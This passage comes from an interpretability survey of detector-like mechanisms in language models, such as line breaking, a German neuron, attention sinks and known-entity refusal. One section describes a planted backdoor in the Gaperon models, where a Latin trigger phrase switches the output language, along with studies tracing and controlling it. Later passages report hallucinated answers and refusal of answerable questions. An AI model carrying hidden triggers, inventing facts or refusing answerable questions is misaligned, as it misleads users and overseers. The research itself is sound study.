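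The break predictor is the best candidate for a two-valued detector, since it is active only when the next word is too long to fit on the line. But the published curves average over many tokens, so they don't show whether the feature stays near one level whenever it is on. The "off" state could also come from the crosscoder's own threshold rather than from the model.

A two-ReLU step could make this decision two-valued. Let $t$ be the length of the next word minus the space left. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, the step is 0 for every word that fits and 1 for every word that doesn't, because $t$ is a whole number and never falls inside the transition zone. A single ReLU neuron would output 1 for "aluminum" but 5 for a word five characters too long. Gurnee and colleagues described features, not the neurons behind them, so either version is possible. The model's estimates also contain errors,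 so its own value of $t$ could fall inside the zone. A dose-response curve, made by varying the estimate in small increments, could distinguish a step from a slope.

There is strong but indirect support for the criterion that changing the detector should change the output. Replacing the count or the characters remaining moves the line break, as the rule predicts. But these quantities are inputs to the detector, and a fully graded mechanism would produce the same results. A direct test would force the break predictor on before "tin" and off before "aluminum". Researchers have tried swapping such yes-or-no variables in a task about prices.

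There is little sign that a different computation takes over at the threshold. The same heads count characters and compare the count with the line width on both sides of it. The feature for "aluminum" remains active when the word doesn't fit, and is one of the main inputs to the break predictor. Only the last stage changes, with break predictors active on one side of the threshold and break suppressors active just across it. Even these overlap in function, because some features of both kinds also lower the logits of long tokens. As a result, if the model is wrong about the next word, the word it writes instead should be short.

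A different computation does follow the line break. Haiku has features for how much space was left on the previous line, which help it predict the next word, since that word must have been too long to fit. However, the line break in the text triggers these features, and they would respond the same way if a person had typed it. On present evidence, line breaking is a threshold decision between two tokens, and nobody has shown that it selects between two computations.

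### Open models and other quantities

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so attempts to reproduce the result have used models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families on text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks and Qwen3-8B 62.5%, but the GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m (63.8%). T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

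The better models also had a curved, ordered representation of the count. It was usually clearest in the third to sixth layers, later than in Haiku, and three dimensions captured nearly all of the variation. These results are correlational. Because every line had the same width, the number of characters used also determines the number left, so a probe trained on one could be detecting the other.

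Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's count follows a helix in three dimensions at layer 5. Removing those dimensions made its line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random ones did not. The team then trained a small set of extra weights to bring the count closer to an ideal helix, without training on line breaks. This reduced the average distance between the predicted and correct line break from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

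A cleaner count doesn't account for most of that improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Ordinary training gave the best results but hardly changed the helix. The model needs the count to break lines, but much of its error must come from other parts of the process.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a smooth spiral in Gemma 3 4B only around layers 18 to 22, although the count dimensions had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5. Searching for the clearest spiral would have missed the layers where the effect was stronger. The paper also found that seven of the eight cleanest position features at layer 20 each matched the response of a single neuron. At least in that layer, the overlapping ranges belong to the model and are not just a product of the feature dictionary.

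All three studies focus on the count and don't examine the final decision. Work on other tasks doesn't examine it either, but does show that the comparison stage is not specific to line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences that had a set number of words and ended in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length and track how much of the sentence is left. As in Haiku, the current position and the target lie on curves that the heads align, and the heads respond most strongly at different distances from the end.

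The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. In one experiment, a prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, and the model had to predict where a third would end. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing delimiters with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually predicted an end near the shorter length. The heads' combined output grows smoothly as the end approaches, with no jump at the target. The published curves are medians over many sentences, which could blur a sharper change, but they suggest this stage is graded here too.

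*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined other ordered quantities in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, including bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. Bracket depth and table column each varied mainly along one dimension, while indentation needed two or three and the size of numbers needed four or five. The numbers had no clear order in those dimensions, although probes could partly recover the size.

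The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. Probes for depth scored at least 99% on their training examples but only 53% to 57% on new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were also nearly identical, and only depth 0 differed clearly. That looks more like a distinction between inside and outside brackets than a count. Bassi and Tomar replaced the relevant dimensions with those from another value, but they measured the effect on their probes and not on the model's output, so it is unclear whether the models use any of these representations. There also doesn't seem to be one general direction for order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B orders digits, months and size adjectives in separate subspaces.

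### Comparing years in GPT-2

An earlier study found a comparison mechanism that doesn't need a yes-or-no value. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. They identified a small circuit for the task, in which the final feed-forward layers raise the probability of end years later than the start year.

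In this example, all 67 continuations from 33 to 99 are correct. The network can adjust each candidate's logit by comparing it with the start year, without first reducing the comparison to a single answer. Changing the start year from 1732 to 1733 makes only one of the 67 invalid. In line breaking, one extra character can change the correct output from the intended word to a line break, so the model has to turn its estimates into a single choice.

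Hanna and colleagues found that related tasks also activate the greater-than circuit. GPT-2 can compare years but isn't good at breaking lines, probably because it lacks a good character count to compare. In T-Tech's tests, the best linear probe explained only 36% of the variation in GPT-2's character position, compared with 79% in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in Gemma-2-9B.

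## Detectors that turn a later computation on

For line breaking, the evidence for a detector is stronger than the evidence that it leads to a different computation. The detectors below usually have stronger evidence for the later computation. They respond to kinds of text, such as German or program code, and researchers have found parts of the model's computation that depend on them. But properties such as being in German rarely have a natural scale, which makes it hard to look for a threshold.

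### A neuron that responds to German

The simplest of these detectors is a single neuron in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. It belongs to a family of neurons that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and discovered using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. The strictest kind of probe reads one neuron and labels the text as German if that neuron's activation is above a cutoff. The team found such neurons for human languages, programming languages and sources such as patent documents. One neuron in a larger Pythia model responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word.

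Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied the German neuron, which is number 669 in layer 3 (L3N669). They collected 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, all from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They fitted the cutoff on 16,000 of these and tested it on the other 4,000. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.97. This score combines *precision* $P$, the share of activations labelled German that really came from German text, with *recall* $R$, the share of activations from German text that the probe labelled German:

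$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall are both 0.97 and the test set is half German, the probe mislabels about 120 of the 4,000 activations.

A probe can score well on a neuron that doesn't have two distinct levels, as long as its German and English activations hardly overlap. The German activations could still cover a wide range. Parliamentary speeches are also nearly always in one language, so the test contains few inputs near a threshold. The French neuron in the earlier study also activated on French names in text that wasn't French, which hints at what happens in between. Testing L3N669 on text with a gradually rising share of German words would show whether its activation jumps or rises smoothly.

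### Direct and indirect effects

To find out what the neuron does, Quirke and colleagues held it at its average value on English text while the model processed German text. This kept the neuron in its normal "off" state rather than somewhere between off and on. The model's *loss* on German text, which increases as the model gives less probability to the correct next token, rose by over 10%.

A neuron can have this effect in two ways. Its *direct effect* is to raise or lower some logits through its own output, which stays in the residual stream until the model converts the stream into logits. Its *indirect effect* comes through the layers in between, which also read the stream and may compute something different depending on the neuron.

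Measuring each effect takes two runs of the model. For the direct effect, the researchers first run the model normally and store the activations of every later component. They then run it again with the neuron ablated, but insert the stored activations, so that the later components behave as if the neuron were still on. Only its own contribution to the logits has changed. For the indirect effect, they ablate the neuron in the first run and store what the later components do. In the second run they leave the neuron alone and insert those stored activations. The combinations are:

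| Neuron's own contribution | Later components behave as if the neuron were | Increase in loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | nothing (normal run) |
| off | on | direct effect |
| on | off | indirect effect |
| off | off | total effect |

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total, because loss is not a linear function of the logits.

Both routes matter on ordinary German text. By the direct route, the neuron raises the logits of common German tokens. Quirke and colleagues calculated this by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. On average, 188 frequent German tokens got a strong boost and 188 frequent English ones got almost none. This route isn't a switch, because the neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, and no other component starts or stops.

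The indirect route comes much closer. Neurons in later layers complete three-token sequences that are common in German, but only if the German neuron is active. In effect, they compute a logical AND of whether the text is German and whether the latest tokens begin a particular sequence. For 189 such sequences, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the typical loss, and the increase came through the indirect route.

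That figure is weak evidence about German text in general, because the team selected sequences that depended on the neuron. They looked for cases where the model normally predicted well, ablating the neuron did a lot of damage, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. They also checked that the sequences worked outside their original sentences by placing each one after 20 random common German tokens. The dependence is therefore real, but the share of German sequences that work this way is unknown.

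Another limitation is that these experiments only turn the neuron off. The reverse test would force it on while the model reads English. If the AND description is right, this should have little effect through the indirect route until the text contains the beginning of one of the German sequences. The model should then start to favour the German completion.

### A link that formed slowly

EleutherAI saved checkpoints of the Pythia models throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part of the mechanism appeared. The detector and the completions both appeared early and fairly suddenly. The model learned nearly all the selected sequences around the tenth checkpoint, and the German neuron reached an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. The sequences didn't depend on the neuron at first, but the link developed gradually over the rest of training. Ablating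 the neuron raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100.

It is unclear why the link formed, because the model hardly improved at the sequences while it was forming. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the link reduces interference. A model that stores many sequences in superposition may partly activate a German completion on unrelated text, and making the completion depend on the German neuron would prevent this. The thresholds in Linsefors and Bushnaq's hand-built networks keep inactive circuits silent for the same reason, but for Pythia this explanation is still a guess.

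At some checkpoint, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 score above 0.85. Most of them lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language. Someone who looked only at probe scores around checkpoint 10 would therefore have found many apparent German detectors that the model hardly used. It is similarly unclear how much GPT-2 uses the on/off neurons that Balogh described.

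### A planted phrase that changes the language

A detector can also consist of many components. The most thoroughly studied example is in Gaperon, a family of French-English language models whose developers planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers added to the training data 25,600 English passages that switch to French right after a three-word Latin phrase. The model saw each passage once, among trillions of tokens. In tests on 1,000 new English documents, the phrase made the 8-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B, switch to French 98.9% of the time. A second phrase, planted the same way, made it switch to German 98.3% of the time. The behaviour is harmless, and researchers know exactly what sets it off.

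*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French phrase through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. The main method is activation patching, from a clean run with the phrase into a corrupted run where random noise replaces it. If $D$ is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens, the contribution of the patched activation is

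$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

A recovery of 100% means that restoring this one activation brings back the whole effect of the phrase. Contributions measured one at a time don't have to add up to 100%, because components interact.

In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the phrase's nine tokens into the last token's position. No head contributes more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together contribute 20% to 25%. Restoring the residual stream at that position produced a recovery that followed an S-shaped curve across layers, with its midpoint at layers 4 to 5. The curve plots recovery against depth in the network, not against a property of the input, so despite its shape it isn't a threshold response and shows only that the model assembles the signal over several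 layers.

The exact starting point is less certain. The noise often made the model produce fragments of code or repeated characters instead of English, so the team repeated some measurements with common English words in place of the phrase. Most results agreed within about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3 recovery was 47% with the words and 1% with noise, probably because the noise had ruined the other positions that heads in the next layers read from.

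The heads usually respond to the phrase whatever order its words are in. It works at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 70% of the time when the words are completely reversed. But when the nine tokens were scrambled so that the words themselves broke up, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% of prompts with the real phrase. The heads probably combine tokens into words first and then add the words' contributions together. This would explain why word order usually matters little, since a sum is the same in any order, but not why the reversed phrase works less often.

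In the second stage, the signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes don't detect. Between layers 17 and 26, probes that work on natural French classify the residual stream as English, even though the model is about to write French. The paper describes the signal as perpendicular to the model's normal direction for French. This is less certain than the probe result, because French and English sentences did not differ along a consistent direction in layers 16 to 29.

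In the third stage, the final feed-forward layer turns the signal into higher logits for French tokens. This layer accounts for about 63% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22% on average, but its contribution varied a lot between prompts, and the team could not establish what this attention does.

Replacing the residual stream at the last position with its corrupted version removed the French output at every layer. This was inevitable in the final layers, because the model computes the next token's logits from that position alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where attention could still have copied the signal again from earlier tokens of the phrase but evidently didn't. The last position also carries everything else the model needs to write the next token, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense, so researchers need a more selective intervention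 to change the language without breaking the model.

### New trigger, existing language components

The planted phrase doesn't seem to need special machinery to switch the model to French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the attention heads that respond to the phrases with the heads that carry the language of ordinary text. To find the first group, they patched head outputs from prompts with a real phrase into prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. To find the second, they patched from prompts with a French or German context into prompts with an English one. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects in each group.

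Across the 1B, 8B and 24B models, the two groups had a *Jaccard index* of 0.18 to 0.43. This is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two groups combined, so for groups of ten it means three to six shared heads. Random groups would have an index below 0.01. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out most clearly in both groups for French were in layers 27 and 30, many layers after the phrase is assembled. The model had to learn to recognise the phrase, but could then use components that already controlled the output language.

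Lasnier and colleagues also ablated the shared heads to test whether they were necessary. The models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the phrase, but the two larger models showed no significant change on French text. The team suggests that French is a default for these models, which saw a great deal of it in training. The result would be the same if the models had backup routes for French.

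The groups of heads for French, German, Italian and Spanish also overlap substantially. In the 8B model, different languages typically share five to eight of their top ten heads. The model seems to use many of the same heads for every language and to pass different information through them. If so, the idea of a switch between two computations fits less well, because the phrase changes what those heads write while most of the computation after the switch involves the same components as before.

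### Detecting the phrase and controlling its effect

A component may respond perfectly to a trigger and still be useless for changing what the trigger does. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this systematically on Gaperon with features from sparse autoencoders. A feature counted as a detector if it separated prompts containing the trigger phrase from other text, and as a *causal handle* if it could change the output language.

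To find detectors, they recorded whether each feature was active on the last token of "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the phrase that triggers the switch to French. They compared this with random training text and with ordinary requests to translate into French. The translation requests help distinguish detectors of the phrase from features for French or for translation in general. To find features that control the switch, they tried to stop it by removing a set of candidate features from prompts with the phrase, and to start it by adding a single feature to English prompts without the phrase.

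In layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, features from the attention output, the feed-forward layer and the residual stream could all identify the French phrase with an F1 score of 1.0. The attention and feed-forward features had almost no effect on the output language, and adding the best of them produced French in about 2% of continuations. But removing the candidate features of the best residual-stream autoencoder cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of its features to ordinary English prompts raised the rate to 89%.

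The position of layer 15 explains much of this difference. Earlier heads have already written the signal into the residual stream by then, so an attention head or feed-forward neuron in layer 15 can read it and respond reliably. But that component's own output adds only a little to the stream, and removing it leaves the signal in place.

These results come from the best of many autoencoders, most of which were much less effective. The successful ones were also trained on data with extra copies of the phrases, which made up about 1% of the examples. When the phrases made up a realistic share, about 0.02%, the best layer-15 feature still produced French 95% of the time, but removing features lowered the phrase's success rate by at most 38 percentage points.

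Success in suppressing the switch is also poor evidence that it can be induced, and vice versa. For the German phrase in the 8B model, removing one set of layer-15 features reduced the rate of German from 92% to zero, but in a sweep across all layers, adding a feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. The French phrase in the 1B model showed the reverse pattern at layer 8, where one feature induced French in 98% of continuations but no removal lowered the phrase's success by more than 5 points.

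Antoun and colleagues attribute the failure to induce German to the training data, less than 1% of which was German, but this can't be the whole explanation. When they trained autoencoders on text without the planted phrases, they found a residual feature that made English prompts continue in German 93% of the time, so changing a single direction is evidently enough to switch the model to German. More likely, the features that respond to the German phrase carry only part of the signal, enough that removing them disrupts the switch but too little to cause it alone.

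Very late features are examples of indicators. In the residual stream after the last layer, the feature most associated with the French phrase was active on 95% of prompts with the phrase, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts. Adding it produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing the candidate features there didn't reduce the rate of French, which went from 71% to 77%. By this point the output language is already determined, and the feature mostly tracks it.

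There is good causal evidence in both directions for the French phrase in Gaperon-8B, although the tests removed a group of features and added only one. The evidence that the detector has only two levels, on and off, is much weaker. Antoun and colleagues counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero, which makes any feature look like an on/off detector. Their main type of autoencoder also uses JumpReLU, which imposes its own threshold.

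The reversed phrase is one of the few inputs that work only some of the time, succeeding on 70% of prompts. The detector could be fully on for those prompts and off for the rest, or it could be partly on for all prompts, with the surrounding text determining whether each one succeeds. Measuring the residual signal before the autoencoder's threshold could distinguish these explanations, because the values would form two clusters in the first case and one in the second.

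### Attention heads that go dormant

In the German and Latin cases, a detector influences components that come after it. An attention head can act as both the detector and the component it influences, because its attention weights determine both whether it responds and what it adds to the residual stream. These weights always sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. Many heads give nearly all their attention to the first token of a text, which researchers call an *attention sink*. A head copies a *value vector* from each position it attends to. The first token's value vector is usually tiny, so a head that attends only to that token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

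*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a clear example in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. Head 25 is an attention sink on Wikipedia articles but attends to various other tokens in code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero raised the loss on code considerably but hardly changed the loss on Wikipedia. The third criterion requires this kind of difference, although the result concerns a single head.

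They also built a small task in which one component takes over the whole prediction from another. In its character sequences, the next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities based on Shakespeare. When the current character is "t", "e" or a space, however, the next character is a copy of the previous one, so "at" is followed by "a". They trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer on this task. Removing the feed-forward layer made the ordinary predictions little better than chance but left copying much better than chance. Removing the head did not affect the ordinary predictions but made copying worse than chance.

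The network clearly uses different components on the two sides of the rule, which shows that training can produce such a split. But the researchers wrote the rule into the data, and a character either is one of the three triggers or isn't, so the experiment can't show how a head responds to a property that varies gradually.

The dormant state is also not exactly zero. In a simplified version of the same network, suppose that the first token has an attention score of $\alpha$ and $M$ other tokens have a score of zero. The other tokens then still receive a share of

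$$\frac{M}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

of the attention. Guo and colleagues proved that, if the first token's value vector stays fixed and uniform, $\alpha$ grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time. The remaining share therefore shrinks with the square root of training time, and gets ever smaller without disappearing.

An attention head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B has a simpler condition: it attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe it as an "if-else" statement. Of the tokens they examined, the apostrophe had the largest value vector and the first token the smallest, so the head's output is large when it attends to an apostrophe and close to zero when it attends to the first token.

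Most attention sinks may have nothing to do with switching. Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, and argue that the main benefit of sinks is to stop a deep network from mixing information between tokens too much. A head that was dormant on every text would serve that purpose without switching. To show that a head switches, researchers must find inputs that make it active.

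Later work has explained why the off state takes this form. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a task where a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. In a model with one layer of standard attention, nearly perfect performance requires a sink at every unmarked position. If the head gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens there, it would have to shrink their value vectors to almost nothing to output zero, and it could then no longer output their average at the marked position. For deeper models, the paper proves only that a sink must appear in at least one layer and at least one position. ReLU attention doesn't need sinks, because its weights don't have to sum to 1.

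*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports a matching experiment in which a single head had to output nothing for flagged tokens and reproduce all the others. Training led to a sink in every run, although the head could in principle have spread its attention so that the contributions of different tokens cancelled out.

A head can also stop moving information between tokens while still producing output. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *hard* attention switch, where a head's output is zero for some tokens, from a *soft* one, where the head may instead attend only to the current token. A head that attends only to the current token still changes the residual stream, much as a feed-forward layer does. Súkeník and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a head is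 a hard switch exactly when it is a sink for those tokens. Their definition concerns whether the output is sometimes zero and doesn't require a narrow transition between zero and the active state.

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, would be classed as inactive in a survey that used only ordinary text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that these heads behave as pure sinks on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. But when the input was a random sequence followed by an exact copy of itself, the heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching positions in the second half.

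Whether a head counts as dormant also depends on the measure. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared several scores for inactivity, setting each score's cutoff to select about 10% of heads, and found that the scores selected different heads. Even studies that measure attention to the first token use different cutoffs. Barbero and colleagues count a head as a sink if it gives that token an average weight above 30%, while Súkeník and colleagues require at least 40%. Any such cutoff can make a gradual change look like a switch, as when a head's average weight on the first token rises slowly from 35% to 45% and crosses the 40% cutoff.

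### One neuron or many components

Single-neuron detectors are much easier to find and test, but they may matter less in large models. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that setting one neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model may spread French detection across several neurons or have other ways of recognising French, so a small effect from one neuron doesn't mean that the model lacks a detector.

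Gaperon-8B contains a detector of that kind. Its single heads have small effects, which can be distinguished from noise because the effects on control prompts were close to zero. The heads all write to the same position, where their contributions add up, so one direction in the residual stream can control the output language even though no single head does. When many components form a detector, it is often better to look for the place where their outputs add up than to rank the components.

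The three kinds of detector could also produce two flat levels in different ways. Pythia's neurons use GELU, which has no upper limit, so the German neuron stays at a steady "on" value only if its input is steady or later neurons level off its output. In Gaperon, a sum of contributions from many heads would rise in stages as more of the phrase came together. A single step would have to come from somewhere else, such as the final feed-forward layer.

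An attention head's weight on any position must lie between 0 and 1. A head that divides its attention between the first token and one other has two stable levels in practice if the two rarely get similar scores on real text. For head 25 in Llama 2-7B, the published comparison uses only clear cases of prose and code. Mixed text, such as code with long comments or articles that quote programs, would be a better test. If the head's attention to the first token were nearly always close to 0 or 1 on such text, the head would satisfy the first criterion as well.

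## Default responses that a detector turns off

The detectors in the previous section start a computation, such as completing a German phrase. A detector can also work the other way round. A *default feature* promotes one response on every input, and the detector suppresses it when some condition holds. A simple version is

$$d = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - we),$$

where $d$ is the activity of the default feature, $b$ is its level when nothing suppresses it, $e$ is the detector's value and $w$ is the strength of the suppression. At $e = 0$ the default is fully on. As $e$ rises, the default weakens in proportion, and it reaches zero at $e = b/w$. The formula therefore gives a two-valued default only if $e$ itself jumps between two levels.

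With this design, the default response stays in place if the detector fails to respond. If the detector responds when it shouldn't, it removes the default, and the answer comes from whatever else the model has computed. Ablating the detector restores the default response, whereas ablating a component usually removes a response.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of such a sports figure. Without the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable there, since a sentence like this nearly always ends with the name of a sport. Later training taught the model not to guess when it answers as an assistant.

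In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that produce the apology. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder of 30 million features and drew *attribution graphs*, which show how the features active on one prompt strengthen or weaken each other and the output. A graph describes the replacement model, not Haiku itself, so they tested its predictions by changing features in Haiku.

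On the Batkin question, features for sports promoted the name of a sport, but "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. The input to the "can't answer" features came partly from features that are active on chat prompts in general, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. "Unknown name" features strengthened them further. The "unknown name" features received input from the pieces of the name and from a general feature for first names, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

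When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the default. Lindsey and colleagues then changed some of these features directly:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
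| Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | The model sometimes answers with a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" features | No refusal |

The first two results support the proposed link in both directions, although the second is weaker evidence than a plain refusal would have been. The third result doesn't fit the proposed link. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the team concluded that the features and connections they found were only part of the mechanism.

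### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The detector should turn off the default only when the model has the answer. If it responds to a familiar name instead, it may turn off the default when the model lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write.

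Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active here, though more weakly. When the team strongly suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model refused. The team ran the reverse test with Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors. Haiku normally declines to name a paper by Batson, and none of the "known answer" features are active. When the team strengthened those features, the model made up a paper.

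The formula above shows why weak recognition can be enough to turn off the default. In an example with invented numbers, $b = 1$, $w = 2$, and the detector's value is 1 for Jordan and 0.6 for Karpathy. In both cases $1 - 2e$ is negative, so the default is at zero. It no longer keeps the model from answering either question, although the model has the fact for only one of them. For Karpathy it has only related knowledge, such as his field of research, which favours a plausible title over a true one.

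This explains one kind of false answer. The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and it doesn't show how often a default that was wrongly turned off is the cause.

### Steering recognition in Gemma and Llama

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features for known and unknown names in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They tested the models on tens of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and not the other across all four types of name.

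The best features generalised well. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men". On ordinary web text, the activity of such features had almost no correlation with the probability that the model gave each token. This suggests that they do not only track predictability, which could also distinguish famous titles from invented ones because the rest of a famous title is easy to guess.

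The features came from the *base model*, the version before chat training, but they affected refusals in the chat version. Adding the unknown-name direction to the residual stream made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one case, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would normally decline to answer questions about.

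For these tests, Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the whole residual stream, so the model was far from its normal state. The effect can be irregular. Asked about Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, the model invented a birthplace with no added vector, declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. In a more convincing test, the team added no vector and instead edited the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals dropped sharply.

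The same features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. This is closer to a change of computation than the refusals are, because it alters whether the model retrieves the fact at all, but it is still a change in degree.

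The results were less consistent in other models. In Gemma 2 9B, the effects on refusal were smaller, and only one of ten comparisons showed the best unknown-name feature reducing attention to names significantly more than a random feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-name direction increased refusals, but adding the known-name direction didn't reduce them.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether recognition has a threshold. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that the model had some information about but not enough to count as known, which are the names that would fall in a transition zone. Like Antoun and colleagues, they used JumpReLU autoencoders and counted any value above zero as active. The detector is also not very reliable on new names. Of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active on only 53% in Gemma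 2 2B and 76% in Llama.

It is also unclear whether recognition suppresses the default in Gemma, as it does in Haiku. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) places the known-name feature in layer 13 and the unknown-name feature in layer 15, so the first could suppress the second. Ferrando and colleagues steered each feature separately, which doesn't test whether one suppresses the other.

A model can detect unknown names perfectly and still not refuse to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that completely separated invented names from real ones but lowered the logits of refusal words. When the question was about the capital of "Norlandia", the late layers instead pushed the output toward repeating the name. The rest of the residual stream was typically about 12 times as large as the part along the detecting direction, so that part had little influence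 on the output.

A blog post, *Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. By the post's counts, it also declined 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what the probe detected. Many of the unanswerable questions asked for opinions or predictions, and answering those isn't always a mistake. Still, the comparison suggests that this signal is at most an indicator.

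### Asking a model about an injected vector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces a default response in much more detail. The study uses Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer chat model from Google, and a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025. In this test, researchers add a vector for a concept to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought.

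To make the vector for "bread", they took the model's activation at layer 37 on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They then changed the residual stream at that layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. The prompt told the model that half of the trials would contain an injected thought. At a strength of 4, it reported one in 38% of injected trials, averaged over 500 concepts. It reported none when the researchers had injected nothing. This zero rate depends on the wording, though. The prompt numbers each trial from 1 to 10, and changing the number to 30 reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

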